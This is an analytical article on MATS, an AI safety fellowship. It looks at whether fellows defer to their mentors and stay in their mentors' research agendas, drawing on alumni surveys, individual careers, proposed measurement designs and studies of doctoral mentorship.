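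The data can't rule out that mentors reward fellows for repeating the mentor's framing, because reviewers judged how good a plan was, not how closely it matched the mentor's views. The correlation could also be weaker because fellows can submit one plan as a team, the scoring criteria changed between cohorts, and some mentors in summer 2023 had told fellows to put research ahead of the plan. Mentors' ratings also mostly reflect one general impression, a pattern that MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds in four cohorts. None of the ratings covers whether the fellow agrees with the mentor.

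### Whether early deference does harm

One reader of MATS's 2023 post thought MATS worried too much about deference. The reader argued that naive ideas spread partly because newcomers rely on equally inexperienced peers for their skills and taste, so the field may suffer from too little deference. On this view, anyone who thinks the field is making progress should expect newcomers to learn from experienced people and to defer to them at first. The reader wanted more mentors who were willing to teach, and cited Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has mentored at MATS, as saying that the field was short of mentorship.

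MATS mostly agreed. It replied that mentors' accumulated knowledge is extremely useful for producing strong, original researchers, and that it had generally refused to accept fellows without mentors for this reason. It said that if nobody learns how experts think, the field fills up with overconfident beginners who repeat old mistakes. MATS tries to prevent this by selecting people who can learn from a mentor. It also said that the field gets stuck in its existing approaches if everybody learns how experts think and then defers to them, which it tries to prevent by getting fellows to argue with their peers.

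Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that training researchers takes so long because it often requires apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer", or passing on things that are hard to put into words. If he is right, some deference is unavoidable, because a fellow can't check reasons the mentor can't state and has to try the advice and see what happens. That works well for learning when to abandon an experiment, because the result usually arrives within days, but much less well for learning which catastrophe to worry about, where any feedback may take years. So it makes sense for newcomers to trust their mentor more about methods than about threat models.

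The two sides therefore disagree more about when fellows should stop deferring to their mentor than about whether they should defer at first. MATS expects fellows to examine the mentor's assumptions during the programme, while the reader was content to leave that until later. Neither had data on how many fellows ever examine those assumptions.

### Fellows without a view of their own

A harsher criticism appeared in late 2025 in the comments on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd had said that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years. A commenter who recruits for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had clearly got worse. The commenter claimed that by the end of a programme, half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all" and lost interest when the conversation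 turned to strategy.

Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half of the fellows was wrong. But he thought the average fellow now spends much more time on machine-learning experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, which he considered good. He said MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows preferred the seminars. Another commenter suspected that fellows skip the workshops and reading groups because they are competing for extension funding. Kidd doubted that the pressure was very large, since 75% of the previous cohort had been accepted for the extension.

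Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 called the criticism "sadly somewhat true". They had met fellows in 2025 who showed no particular concern about existential risk and seemed never to have thought about it, but they believed most fellows were very concerned. Their evidence was an informal poll in which a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the subject. Pre-orders are a poor measure because people can understand a risk without buying that book, or buy it without understanding much.

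MATS could get better evidence from the Research Plans, since every fellow who writes one has to describe a threat model. In winter 2023–24 the median score for that part was 15 out of 20, which doesn't suggest that half of the fellows had nothing to say. But fellows had hours to write it and could get help from their mentor, their peers and a research manager, whereas the Lightcone commenter was describing conversations. A fellow might well write a decent threat model in week 5 and be unable to explain it at a party in week 10, which would itself be a sign of deference.

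Even if the critics are right, the programme may not be the cause. One commenter suggested that early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that as most of them took part and cohorts grew, newer fellows had less background. Another said that when a field grows slowly, newcomers have time to absorb its culture and strategic thinking and pass them on, but that fast growth disrupts this process. If so, the speed at which newcomers learn these things limits how fast programmes can safely grow. This is plausible, but no one has measured that speed.

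Kidd and the Lightcone commenter agree that many MATS mentors now care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research. Kidd considers this "a feature, not a bug", and says that even the mentors the commenter admires seem to think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. The commenter accepts that people often can, but is very pessimistic about recruiting those who don't already care deeply about the risk. Kidd adds that mentors may value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments.

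This criticism looks like the opposite of MATS's worry in 2023, which was that fellows would adopt their mentor's views too readily. Now the concern is that they finish without any views. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice, since in both cases a fellow spends months on the mentor's project without having worked out why it matters. Fellows who don't take up their mentor's views are therefore not necessarily thinking independently. A fellow who never discusses strategy with the mentor may defer more completely than one who argues about it every week and ends up agreeing.

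Another commenter, whom Kidd addresses as Jeremy, was more concerned about which views the mentors held. He accused MATS of dropping nearly all of its mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replacing them with people working on easier ones. Kidd said that this referred to two mentors, and that MATS had made a difficult decision with advice from its selection committee and feedback from previous fellows. Jeremy later called his comment "a bit cruel" and praised how MATS is run, but still thought that MATS, like most of the field, has the wrong research priorities. If he is right, even a fellow who questions everything will hear mostly from people with the wrong priorities.

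Ngo, who raised a different objection, isn't convinced that concern about existential risk is the best thing to look for in technical researchers. He would rather have people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. He hadn't seen many of them at a recent MATS poster session, where most projects struck him as fairly shallow, though he acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months. He contrasted this with his own three-month internship under Owain Evans in 2017, which he mostly spent thinking about AI safety. The internship produced a few blog posts and nothing very impressive on paper, but he believes it helped push him to think more deeply afterwards.

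Ngo also blamed incentives. He argued that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily recognise as achievements. For his latest MATS cohort, he had therefore tried to pick people who would be happy to sit and think without feeling they had to produce something, but he didn't yet know how well this would work.

A would-be applicant with no technical background said it was incredibly hard to find a stream where they could think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. A newcomer with the same aim will probably have to look for one of the few mentors who say they want this, or do much of the thinking before the programme starts.

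## Whether graduates stay in their mentor's line of work

MATS publishes the share of its alumni who still work in AI safety, but nobody seems to have published how many still work on their mentor's agenda. Any answer has to be inferred from extension figures, surveys and individual careers.

### Staying in AI safety

MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from about 80% in January 2026. Part of the drop may come from adding newer graduates, because when MATS advertised the previous cohort, it specified that its 80% figure covered people who had graduated before 2025. Judging by the size of the two 2025 cohorts, about 175 of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by January finished that year. If the older alumni stayed at 80%, an overall figure of 75% implies that about two-thirds of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. Some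 of the others may still have been looking for a job or finishing a degree.

The most detailed public evidence comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The survey got 72 responses, a rate of 46%. Of those who responded, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which together make up the 78% that MATS reported. The 29% is harder to interpret, because "independently" could describe a well-funded researcher or somebody between jobs.

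With a 46% response rate, the share of respondents working on alignment could differ a lot from the share among all alumni. The 72 respondents came from a total of about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. About 56 respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would therefore range from 36% (56 of 157) if no non-respondents were working on alignment to 90% (141 of 157) if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share would be about 57%.

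The result also depends on the categories. A graduate who had moved into AI policy might fit neither of the two alignment categories despite still working on AI risk. MATS counted one respondent (1.4%) in AI capabilities, or work to make AI systems more powerful. It later described three alumni who had chosen that category, two of whom answered too late for the statistics. According to MATS, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third supported safety-related start-ups. At least two of the three could reasonably have chosen a different category.

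MATS said in 2024 that it was also looking up where each graduate worked, since that information is usually public. If the 75% figure comes from that search, non-response affects it less than it affects the survey. But MATS doesn't define "working in the field" when it gives the figure.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside count, reached a similar result. It examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the author produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgment, and describes it as directional. The profiles also probably cover only a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter pointed out that people who have left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, but also thought some senior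 researchers might remove it to avoid unsolicited messages.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The available analysis covers 106 of them, from the summer 2023 group onwards, and its employment figures look wrong. Its table shows that about 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models), so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. Someone on a lab's safety team could be in both, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of respondents worked at frontier labs, including all 18 from the most recent group. The analysis may have coded the answers incorrectly.

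The commentary doesn't match the table either. It gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. It also says alumni credited MATS with improving their skills less often than with connections or credentials, but skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30 and professional connections 24. In its wider analysis of its selection data, MATS cautions that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and treats it as an upper bound, which still gives the employment columns too much credit.

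### The extension and the first jobs

Most fellows continue their mentor's line of work for at least a few months, because the extension is meant to let them finish what they started. In spring 2024, 50 of the 63 fellows in the MATS cohort applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 36 of those applicants (72%). About 57% of the cohort therefore continued, compared with about 75% more recently. The lower figure partly reflects how hard it was to stay, since the 2024 fellows also had to find their own funding, usually from a grantmaker.

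Almost all of the 36 wanted to continue because they were excited about their research. They generally felt they had only begun to build momentum in the 10-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. Their wish to continue is limited evidence that they will stay in their mentor's line of work, because a fellow who spends four more months finishing a paper on sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding interpretable features inside a network) may not intend to write a second one. The first project the fellow chooses after that paper would be more informative.

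The extension can also loosen a fellow's ties to the mentor. Mentors usually gave less time than in the main programme and expected more independence. About 45% of the fellows worked remotely. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it gave more time to explore independently and to collaborate with people in other streams. Being in the extension is therefore only a rough sign that a fellow is working on the mentor's agenda, particularly now that the extension can last a year.

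Many fellows seem to have been undecided about their careers by the end of the fellowship. Of the 16 MATS surveyed, at least 60% were uncertain about their direction, including whether to do a PhD, whether to work independently, and which research agendas were most promising. Some were evidently still open to a different agenda after more than six months on one.

About five months after the extension, 18 people answered a follow-up. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Of the 18, six were doing independent research and four were pursuing PhDs. MATS gives two figures for the share who had joined established safety organisations, 6% and about 17%, which would be one person or three.

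The same follow-up suggests that who stays in an agenda can depend on the jobs available. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical role unrelated to safety. When a few labs are the main employers in an agenda, a graduate who can't get hired may have to change subject or live on grants, and neither outcome shows that the graduate rejected the mentor's views.

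Other graduates get help from their mentors to stay. In the 2025 survey, 21 respondents credited a reference from their mentor, a count that is less doubtful than the employment columns. In the 2024 survey, 54% said they had met a mentor or adviser through MATS, and 63% said they had met a research collaborator. One graduate was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic and work on model organisms. This could be a mentor hiring a former fellow, but it could equally be someone changing agendas, because MATS doesn't identify the person or their stream.

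A graduate can also continue the research somewhere else. One respondent was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project at Imperial College London, and another was continuing MATS research as a first-year graduate student at Oxford. A third had been discussing research with their mentor for almost two years. Checking only whether graduates worked for their mentor's organisation would miss the first two and possibly the third.

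MATS had the impression that fellows in winter 2023–24 wanted to continue with their current agenda. This fits with how many apply for the extension, but MATS called the impression anecdotal. Asking the same people again two years later would be a better test.

### Six careers

The alumni biographies in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* often name both the mentor and the later job. They are recruitment material, and some are out of date, but they show several ways graduates stay in their mentor's line of work or leave it.

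| Graduate | Mentor at MATS | Later work | Same topic? | Same organisation as mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger | Joint paper, PhD, then alignment stress-testing at Anthropic | Largely | Yes, from 2024 |
| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger | Alignment research at Anthropic | Unclear | Yes |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | Model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute | Largely | No |
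| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | MIRI, AI policy, then the AI Futures Project | At first | At first |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Founded Apollo Research | Partly | No |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | Founded Timaeus | Mostly a new agenda | No |

Treutlein is the clearest example of someone who stayed. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, he joined Hubinger's stream in summer 2022, when Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit. They wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* together, with Hubinger as lead author, and Treutlein published a follow-up paper on giving predictive systems an incentive to be honest. He then began a PhD at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, so an employment check in 2023 would have recorded him as having left his mentor. Since 2024 he has worked at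 Anthropic, where Hubinger had also moved.

Panickssery joined Hubinger's stream a year later. Her MATS project produced a paper on steering Llama 2, a language model, by adding vectors to its internal activations. MATS says she then joined Anthropic, Hubinger's employer, as a research scientist and has mentored newcomers on alignment projects. She stayed in alignment, but the shared employer is weak evidence that she shares Hubinger's agenda, because Anthropic has many research teams and her biography doesn't show how close her work there is to his.

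Bloom's case is nearly the reverse. He was one of Nanda's MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 and now heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he works on interpretability, monitoring models, and the risk of losing control of them. He has also maintained TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library. If he was doing that before MATS, as seems likely, he already worked in Nanda's area when he applied, so his staying in it would be weak evidence of Nanda's influence.

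Larsen stayed in his mentors' line of research for a while and then left it. He worked with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares the following winter, and continued the research at MIRI, Soares's organisation. He then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and later joined the AI Futures Project as a researcher. Larsen says that before MATS he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. He credits MATS with giving him a much deeper view, which he may well have kept when he gave up the research.

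The two founders were in the same cohort and had the same mentor. The winter 2022–23 programme had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's biography *Jesse Hoogland*. While in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped to organise two conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda, and he now runs Timaeus, which pursues it. His biography doesn't credit Hubinger with introducing him to the subject.

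Hobbhahn published work on interpretability during the same programme and now runs Apollo Research. Apollo is best known for testing whether models scheme, which is close to Hubinger's concern with deception, so he partly continued his mentor's line of work. He says Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS, mainly because fellows got to know each other and see each other's research before committing to anything.

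MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It lists Leap Labs among them but doesn't give the founder's stream, so it's unclear whether the founder stayed in their mentor's line of work. Founders are hard to classify in general because they nearly always leave their mentor's organisation but may spend years developing the mentor's ideas.

Hubinger mentored four of the six graduates, and they went on to quite different careers. Joining his stream evidently didn't commit anyone to a particular one. His influence could still have been strong, because all four may have moved closer to his interests than they would have otherwise.

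### When the mentor moves

Mentors also change what they work on. Neel Nanda became known for reverse-engineering small neural networks in detail, and later turned to the pragmatic approach he takes now. Other researchers moved in the same direction. Nathan Labenz mentioned this "recent turn" towards pragmatic interpretability when he interviewed Ryan Kidd in January 2026 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, and wondered whether there was still room for people who wanted to understand everything inside a network.

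Suppose two people learned reverse-engineering from Nanda in 2023. In 2026, one still does it, while the other has switched to pragmatic methods, as Nanda has. Either could count as persisting, the first because they kept to the agenda they joined and the second because they followed their mentor. But a study that compares both graduates with Nanda's current work would record the first as a departure, even though it was Nanda who changed direction.

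The same problem affects Larsen, who left MIRI's technical research for policy, because MIRI has since become more involved in policy itself. Naci Cankaya, another MATS graduate, is listed at MIRI and works on ways to verify how countries develop and use AI, which could support international agreements. Larsen's later career therefore looks closer to MIRI's current work than to the technical research he left.

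An abandoned agenda may still be worth pursuing. Kidd told Labenz there was plenty of room for the older, more ambitious kind of interpretability. He argued that AI systems might eventually do decades of research in a much shorter time, and that progress now would make it easier to hand the work to them. A fellow who continues after the mentor has moved on may need to find someone else to supervise the work or provide a reference.

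Applicants therefore have reason to ask what the mentor expects to be working on in two years, though the mentor may not know. An answer like "probably not this" would matter much more to someone hoping to build a career on the stream's current agenda than to someone who mainly wants to learn how to run experiments.

### How to measure persistence

A simple measure is the share of a graduate's later papers that fall within the mentor's agenda. If a graduate writes five papers after the programme and two fall within the agenda, the share is 40%. This can be compared with the share for all alumni papers. If that is 25%, the graduate's share is 1.6 times the alumni share (0.40 ÷ 0.25).

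With only five papers, a 40% share could easily be chance. If each paper had an independent 25% chance of being on the mentor's agenda, 37% of graduates would write at least two that were. Results for a whole stream would be more informative. If ten graduates wrote 50 papers between them and 20 were on the mentor's agenda, the share would still be 40%, but the probability of getting at least 20 by chance would be only about 1.4%. The real probability would be higher, because papers by the same person tend to be on similar subjects and graduates often write together.

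Before counting who stayed, researchers should list what belonged to the mentor's agenda, using the mentor's papers and project descriptions from the year the fellow joined. They could make a second list from the mentor's current work to see which fellows changed topics along with the mentor. Whoever classifies the papers shouldn't know which stream each author came from, or they may see the mentor's influence where they expect it.

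Papers begun during the main programme or the extension need a separate count. Otherwise, a fellow who publishes a MATS project a year later and then changes subject would appear to have stayed in the mentor's line of work. Counting only projects begun after the extension avoids this, but it takes perhaps two years for enough papers to appear. It would also help to separately report papers co-written with the mentor, since a graduate can stay on the topic without the mentor or follow the mentor to a new one.

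The ratio also depends heavily on how broadly researchers define the agenda. If interpretability accounts for 44% of alumni papers, even a graduate who writes about nothing else can't score higher than 2.3. A graduate who writes one paper in five on agent foundations would score 4 if the subject made up 5% of alumni papers, even though most of their work is on something else. Studies should therefore report the share alongside the ratio.

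In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as LessWrong posts. A study limited to conference papers would miss many of these people, as well as graduates who do secret work or run an organisation. For them, researchers could record whether their main job falls within the mentor's agenda one, two and four years after the programme, though the results might well differ from those based on papers.

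An easier starting point would be people who take part in MATS twice, because MATS already has their records. A commenter on *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that, on average, 10% of each MATS cohort had done the programme before. MATS could check how many of them chose the same mentor or a related stream the second time. They wouldn't represent all participants, since some may have returned because their first stream didn't work out.

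### Comparing fellows with near misses

Many people who apply to an interpretability stream would keep working on interpretability even if every mentor turned them down, so a ratio of 1.6 doesn't show that the mentor influenced their choice. As with beliefs, the best comparison group is the applicants whom the same stream ranked but didn't get.

Suppose that two years later, 40% of the fellows' papers fall within the mentor's agenda, compared with 35% for ranked applicants who narrowly missed a place and 25% for alumni in general. Fellows are 15 percentage points above the general rate. The near misses are 10 points above it without having worked with the mentor, so prior interest probably explains about two-thirds of the gap, leaving 5 points for the effect of getting the place. The fellows' share is only about 1.1 times the near misses' share. If the near misses' share were 26%, getting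 the place would explain almost the whole gap.

The near misses could come from two groups, each useful for a different question. One is applicants who got no place at MATS, including the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. Comparing them with fellows shows the combined effect of the mentor, the other fellows, the funding and the MATS name. Some of these applicants may have left AI safety because they had no income, which would make the comparison overstate how much a mentor's agenda keeps fellows in that line of work.

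Some applicants were ranked by one stream but joined another. They also had a MATS place, so we can learn more about the mentor's influence by comparing them with the first stream's fellows. But some of them chose the other stream because they preferred it. The best comparison is with people who ranked the first stream highest but didn't get in because its mentor preferred someone else. There may be only a few of them in each cohort.

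Mentors may rank the applicants most committed to their agenda highest, in which case even near misses would have been less likely to persist than those accepted, regardless of the fellowship. Comparing the last person a stream accepted with the first it turned away would reduce this problem, but a lottery would work better. When a mentor can't choose between two applicants for the last place, MATS could draw one at random and track both of their careers. The mentor wouldn't end up with a worse fellow by their own judgment, though applicants should know about the lottery in advance.

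Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will reapply and join the same stream later. They are probably among the most committed to the agenda, so dropping them from the comparison would make the remaining near misses look less persistent and the mentor's influence look greater than it is. Researchers should group everyone by the result of their first application, then report how many crossed over.

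If the study measured whether each person's main job is in the agenda, it would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 20%. With waiting lists like that of summer 2026, two cohorts would be enough. Detecting a difference between 40% and 35% would take almost 1,500 people in each group, or more than 20 such cohorts. MATS could therefore find out fairly soon whether mentors have a very large effect on where graduates end up, but a modest effect could go undetected for years.

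Another possible comparison is between Neel Nanda's fellows and the people he turns down after his exploration phase. Both groups have spent five weeks on his kind of research, so comparing them would show only what the longer period adds. If they were equally likely to stay in interpretability, the five weeks might have been enough to persuade them, or they might all have decided before they applied. Following up applicants who never reached the exploration phase would help distinguish these explanations, though Nanda thought less of their applications.

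## What doctoral training shows about staying near a mentor's topic

University records show who supervised whom over many decades, and what both people went on to publish. Alignment fellowships are too young to have similar records. The first MATS fellows finished less than five years ago, and the benefits of a good mentor may take ten years to appear. Researchers have used the university records to ask whether students do better by staying near their mentor's topic or leaving it. Several found that students who moved away did better in the long run, while others found that changing topic sets researchers back. None of these studies could assign students to mentors or topics at random.

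### Students of future prizewinners

The main evidence for leaving a mentor's topic comes from *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020). The researchers followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors attract good students, so to compare mentors who would have attracted similar students, the researchers formed groups of six mentors who were alike on 11 measures, including citations, publications and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize.

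Ma and colleagues counted only those students of future prizewinners who graduated before their mentor won, so the prize's prestige couldn't have attracted them. These students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as the other mentors' students, or 2.1 times after adjusting for other differences. The researchers think the winners passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem or present a result, which people mostly learn by working together.

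The analysis also measured how much students' research topics differed from their mentors' and what share of the students' papers their mentors had co-written. Students whose topics differed more, and those who wrote a smaller share of their papers with their mentor, were more likely to win prizes and to join the US National Academy of Sciences. If topic difference runs from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 goes with about 20% higher odds of a prize and 35% higher odds of joining the Academy. Each extra 10 percentage points of papers written with the mentor goes with odds of a prize that are about a quarter lower according to the regression table, but only the equivalent of about 14% lower according to the text.

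These results don't show that leaving the mentor's topic causes success. The matching makes the mentors comparable, but it doesn't make students who stayed close comparable to students who didn't. Success can also reduce the share of a student's papers that were written with the mentor. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor. One then leaves research, with a share of 100%. The other writes 45 more papers without the mentor, which lowers the share to 10% and gives that student many more chances to win a prize. The analysis adjusts for the student's citations and number of co-authors, but its listed controls don't include the number of papers.

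Early results would have been misleading too. For about ten years after graduating, the future winners' students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other students, before overtaking them. A follow-up two years after a fellowship could therefore miss some of what a good mentor contributes, or even rank mentors in the wrong order.

Mentors may not be good judges of this either. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors. When naming their most successful students, these mentors overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If alignment mentors do the same, a fellow who moves to another agenda may get a less enthusiastic reference than their work deserves.

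### Publishing with an adviser after the PhD

The pattern in computer science is similar. Among 3,401 computer scientists who kept publishing for at least five years after their PhD, 57% stopped writing papers with their adviser almost at once, 34% stopped gradually, and 9% continued to write many papers together. After five years, those who stopped almost at once had the most citations and the highest h-index, which combines how many papers someone has with how often they are cited. Those who continued to write many papers with their adviser also had careers about 10% shorter.

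The groups already differed as students. Those who later stopped writing with their adviser at once had written 49% of their doctoral papers with that adviser, compared with 69% for those who continued. So the more independent graduates may have been better researchers from the start. They also may not have changed topic, because people can stop writing with an adviser and continue the same research alone.

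An invented example shows how much selection could matter. In a group of 100 strong students, 30% will succeed, and in a group of 100 weaker students, 10% will. Independence doesn't change anyone's chances, but 80 of the strong students choose it and only 20 of the weaker ones do. The students who chose independence then have 26 successes out of 100 and the others have 14, so independence appears to almost double the success rate even though it has no effect.

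These figures cover only people who lasted at least five years in research, so they leave out those who left soon after their PhD. Some of those people may have struggled after moving away from their adviser's topic too early, and others may have stayed close to it and then taken a good job in industry. The figures can't show which was more common.

### Learning from two mentors

Many scientists train under a second mentor as postdocs, which lets researchers study how people combine different kinds of expertise. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 combinations of a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral mentor, mostly in neuroscience. It measures how similar researchers' work was by comparing the wording of their abstracts. It counts trainees as successful if they trained at least one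 other researcher, which 60% never did.

Trainees were more likely to succeed if their two mentors worked on different things, and also if their own work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. The most promising combination seems to be connecting two areas while staying close enough to the postdoctoral mentor's work to be useful there. This complicates the advice to leave a mentor's topic, since the postdoctoral mentor is the last one before an independent job.

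The similarity measure excludes papers the trainee wrote with the postdoctoral mentor, so closeness to that mentor probably depends a lot on the trainee's earlier work, often from the PhD. Some of these trainees may have succeeded because they knew something about the new subject when they arrived.

Topic also seems to have mattered less than the mentor's record of training people. Liénard and colleagues estimated that the similarity between the two mentors improved their model's predictions only about a fifth as much as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained per decade. Each additional trainee per decade was associated with 8.9% higher odds that the mentor's trainee would continue in academia.

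The researchers checked whether successful trainees had simply moved to a more prolific mentor or a more active subfield, and found no clear sign of either. They could not rule out other differences between people who choose a second mentor in a new area and people who don't. Their final model used only 2,109 of the 18,856 combinations because many records were incomplete and recent trainees hadn't had time to train anyone.

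Combining different expertise may also be risky. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students with several supervisors went on to supervise more students. But those whose supervisors had more diverse expertise were more likely to supervise many students and also more likely to supervise none. A student who needs a first job would miss much of that risk by looking only at the average.

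### The cost of changing topic

The evidence against leaving a mentor's topic comes from a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hill and colleagues, which describes a "pivot penalty." A reviewer of the working-paper version explains that research has less impact as scientists move further from their previous work (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer praised the data but thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty.

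Established scientists have a lot to lose when they change fields, including specialist knowledge, a reputation and a professional network. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing fields also disadvantages people who have not yet built these up. They examined 171,347 PhD applications to one large US university from 2013 to 2023 and compared the field of each applicant's previous degree with that of the doctoral programme. They measured the distance between fields using the wording of about ten million abstracts.

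Applicants changing field made up 38.5% of the pool. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, the researchers found that an average-sized change of field was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against an overall rate of 15%. That is a relative drop of about 5%, roughly the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized change was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 19%.

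People who changed field published and attracted citations at about the same rate as those who didn't, and were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort by citations. So the extra time and risk brought no obvious reward, at least among those who enrolled. Xiang and colleagues say they can't establish that changing field caused the slower graduation. People who like novelty, for instance, may be more likely both to change field and to leave a programme.

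A reference from someone in the new field may remove much of the disadvantage at admission. The disadvantage was about 74% smaller among applicants with such a referee. This difference was not statistically significant under the study's main measure of distance, but it was under two alternative measures. A professor who has worked with a physicist on biology can plausibly reassure a biology department better than another physicist can.

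The penalty probably doesn't come from a general dislike of research that combines fields. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* finds only modest associations between how interdisciplinary a paper is and how journals and reviewers judge it, and some are positive. A researcher who brings a familiar method to a nearby problem may therefore do fine. Someone who tries to master a new method and a new subject at once can go wrong in more ways.

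### Why both findings can hold

Ma and colleagues measure how far graduates' work is from their mentor's, while Hill and colleagues measure how far researchers move from their own earlier work. A graduate can end up far from the mentor through a series of small changes, each building on the last.

Imagine research topics along a line, with the mentor at 0. One graduate publishes a paper a year at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Another publishes four papers at 0, then a fifth at 5. The first graduate's papers average 3 steps from the mentor, while the second's average only 1. The first therefore looks more independent of the mentor without making a large pivot.

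| | Average distance from mentor | Largest single move |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 3 | 1 |
| Late jump | 1 | 5 |

The studies also measure different kinds of success. A prize may reward one original line of research after many years, while gaps in a researcher's knowledge can immediately weaken a typical paper in an unfamiliar area. Leaving the mentor's topic could lower the average result but raise the chance of an exceptional one. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. The students with diverse supervisors in the study by Wuestman and colleagues fit the pattern, but even the top performers among doctoral students who changed field didn't do unusually well.

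### Choosing an adviser after trying several laboratories

In many biology PhD programmes, students work briefly in several laboratories before joining one. In *Finding a Fit* (2020), Maher, Wofford and colleagues studied how 42 students early in their doctorates chose a laboratory. Among other things, the students considered their relationship with the head of the laboratory and that person's mentoring style and professional stability. The same team had examined the trial periods themselves in *Doctoral Student Experiences in Biological Sciences Laboratory Rotations* (2019), also by interviewing 42 biology students.

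Small qualitative studies can show what students think about, but not whether trying several laboratories leads to a better choice. That would require comparing students who tried several with similar students who had to choose straight away. On a related question, the literature review in *Choosing to succeed* reports that doctoral students who help choose their supervisor are more satisfied and make more progress, and that compatible interests and working styles are associated with success. But a student whom several supervisors want has more choice, and would probably make good progress under any of them.

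Most fellowships offer no comparable trial, and the trials that exist are short. A doctoral student who spends eight weeks in each of three laboratories takes twice as long as an entire 12-week fellowship. A fellow doesn't have that long, but can still ask about the same things, including the mentor's professional stability. This is easy to overlook when reading about an agenda, but a mentor who is about to change employers may have little time for a newcomer.

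### What carries over to a fellowship

#### Twelve weeks and five years

Doctoral students usually leave their mentor's topic after years of working on it. A student who meets an adviser for one hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours with them in five years. A MATS fellow who meets a mentor for the median two hours a week gets 24 hours over the 12-week programme. A fellow who leaves the mentor's topic at the end of the main programme may not yet have learned much of what enabled the graduates in these studies to work alone.

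The advice to become independent therefore applies poorly to a first fellowship, though it may still apply later in a career. The idea that mentors pass on tacit knowledge applies better, but a fellow has less time to acquire that knowledge, and working remotely may make it harder. According to Kellogg Insight, Brian Uzzi, who worked on the prizewinner study, worried that remote work would hurt students because people pass on tacit knowledge best in person.

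The prizewinner study does not help much with choosing a mentor. The future winners had the same visible records as their matched colleagues, so an applicant comparing citations could not have told them apart. A mentor's training record, which Liénard and colleagues found important, is easier to see. An alignment applicant can ask what a mentor's former fellows are doing now, though a mentor who gets the strongest applicants will also tend to have the most successful former fellows.

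#### A young field that changes quickly

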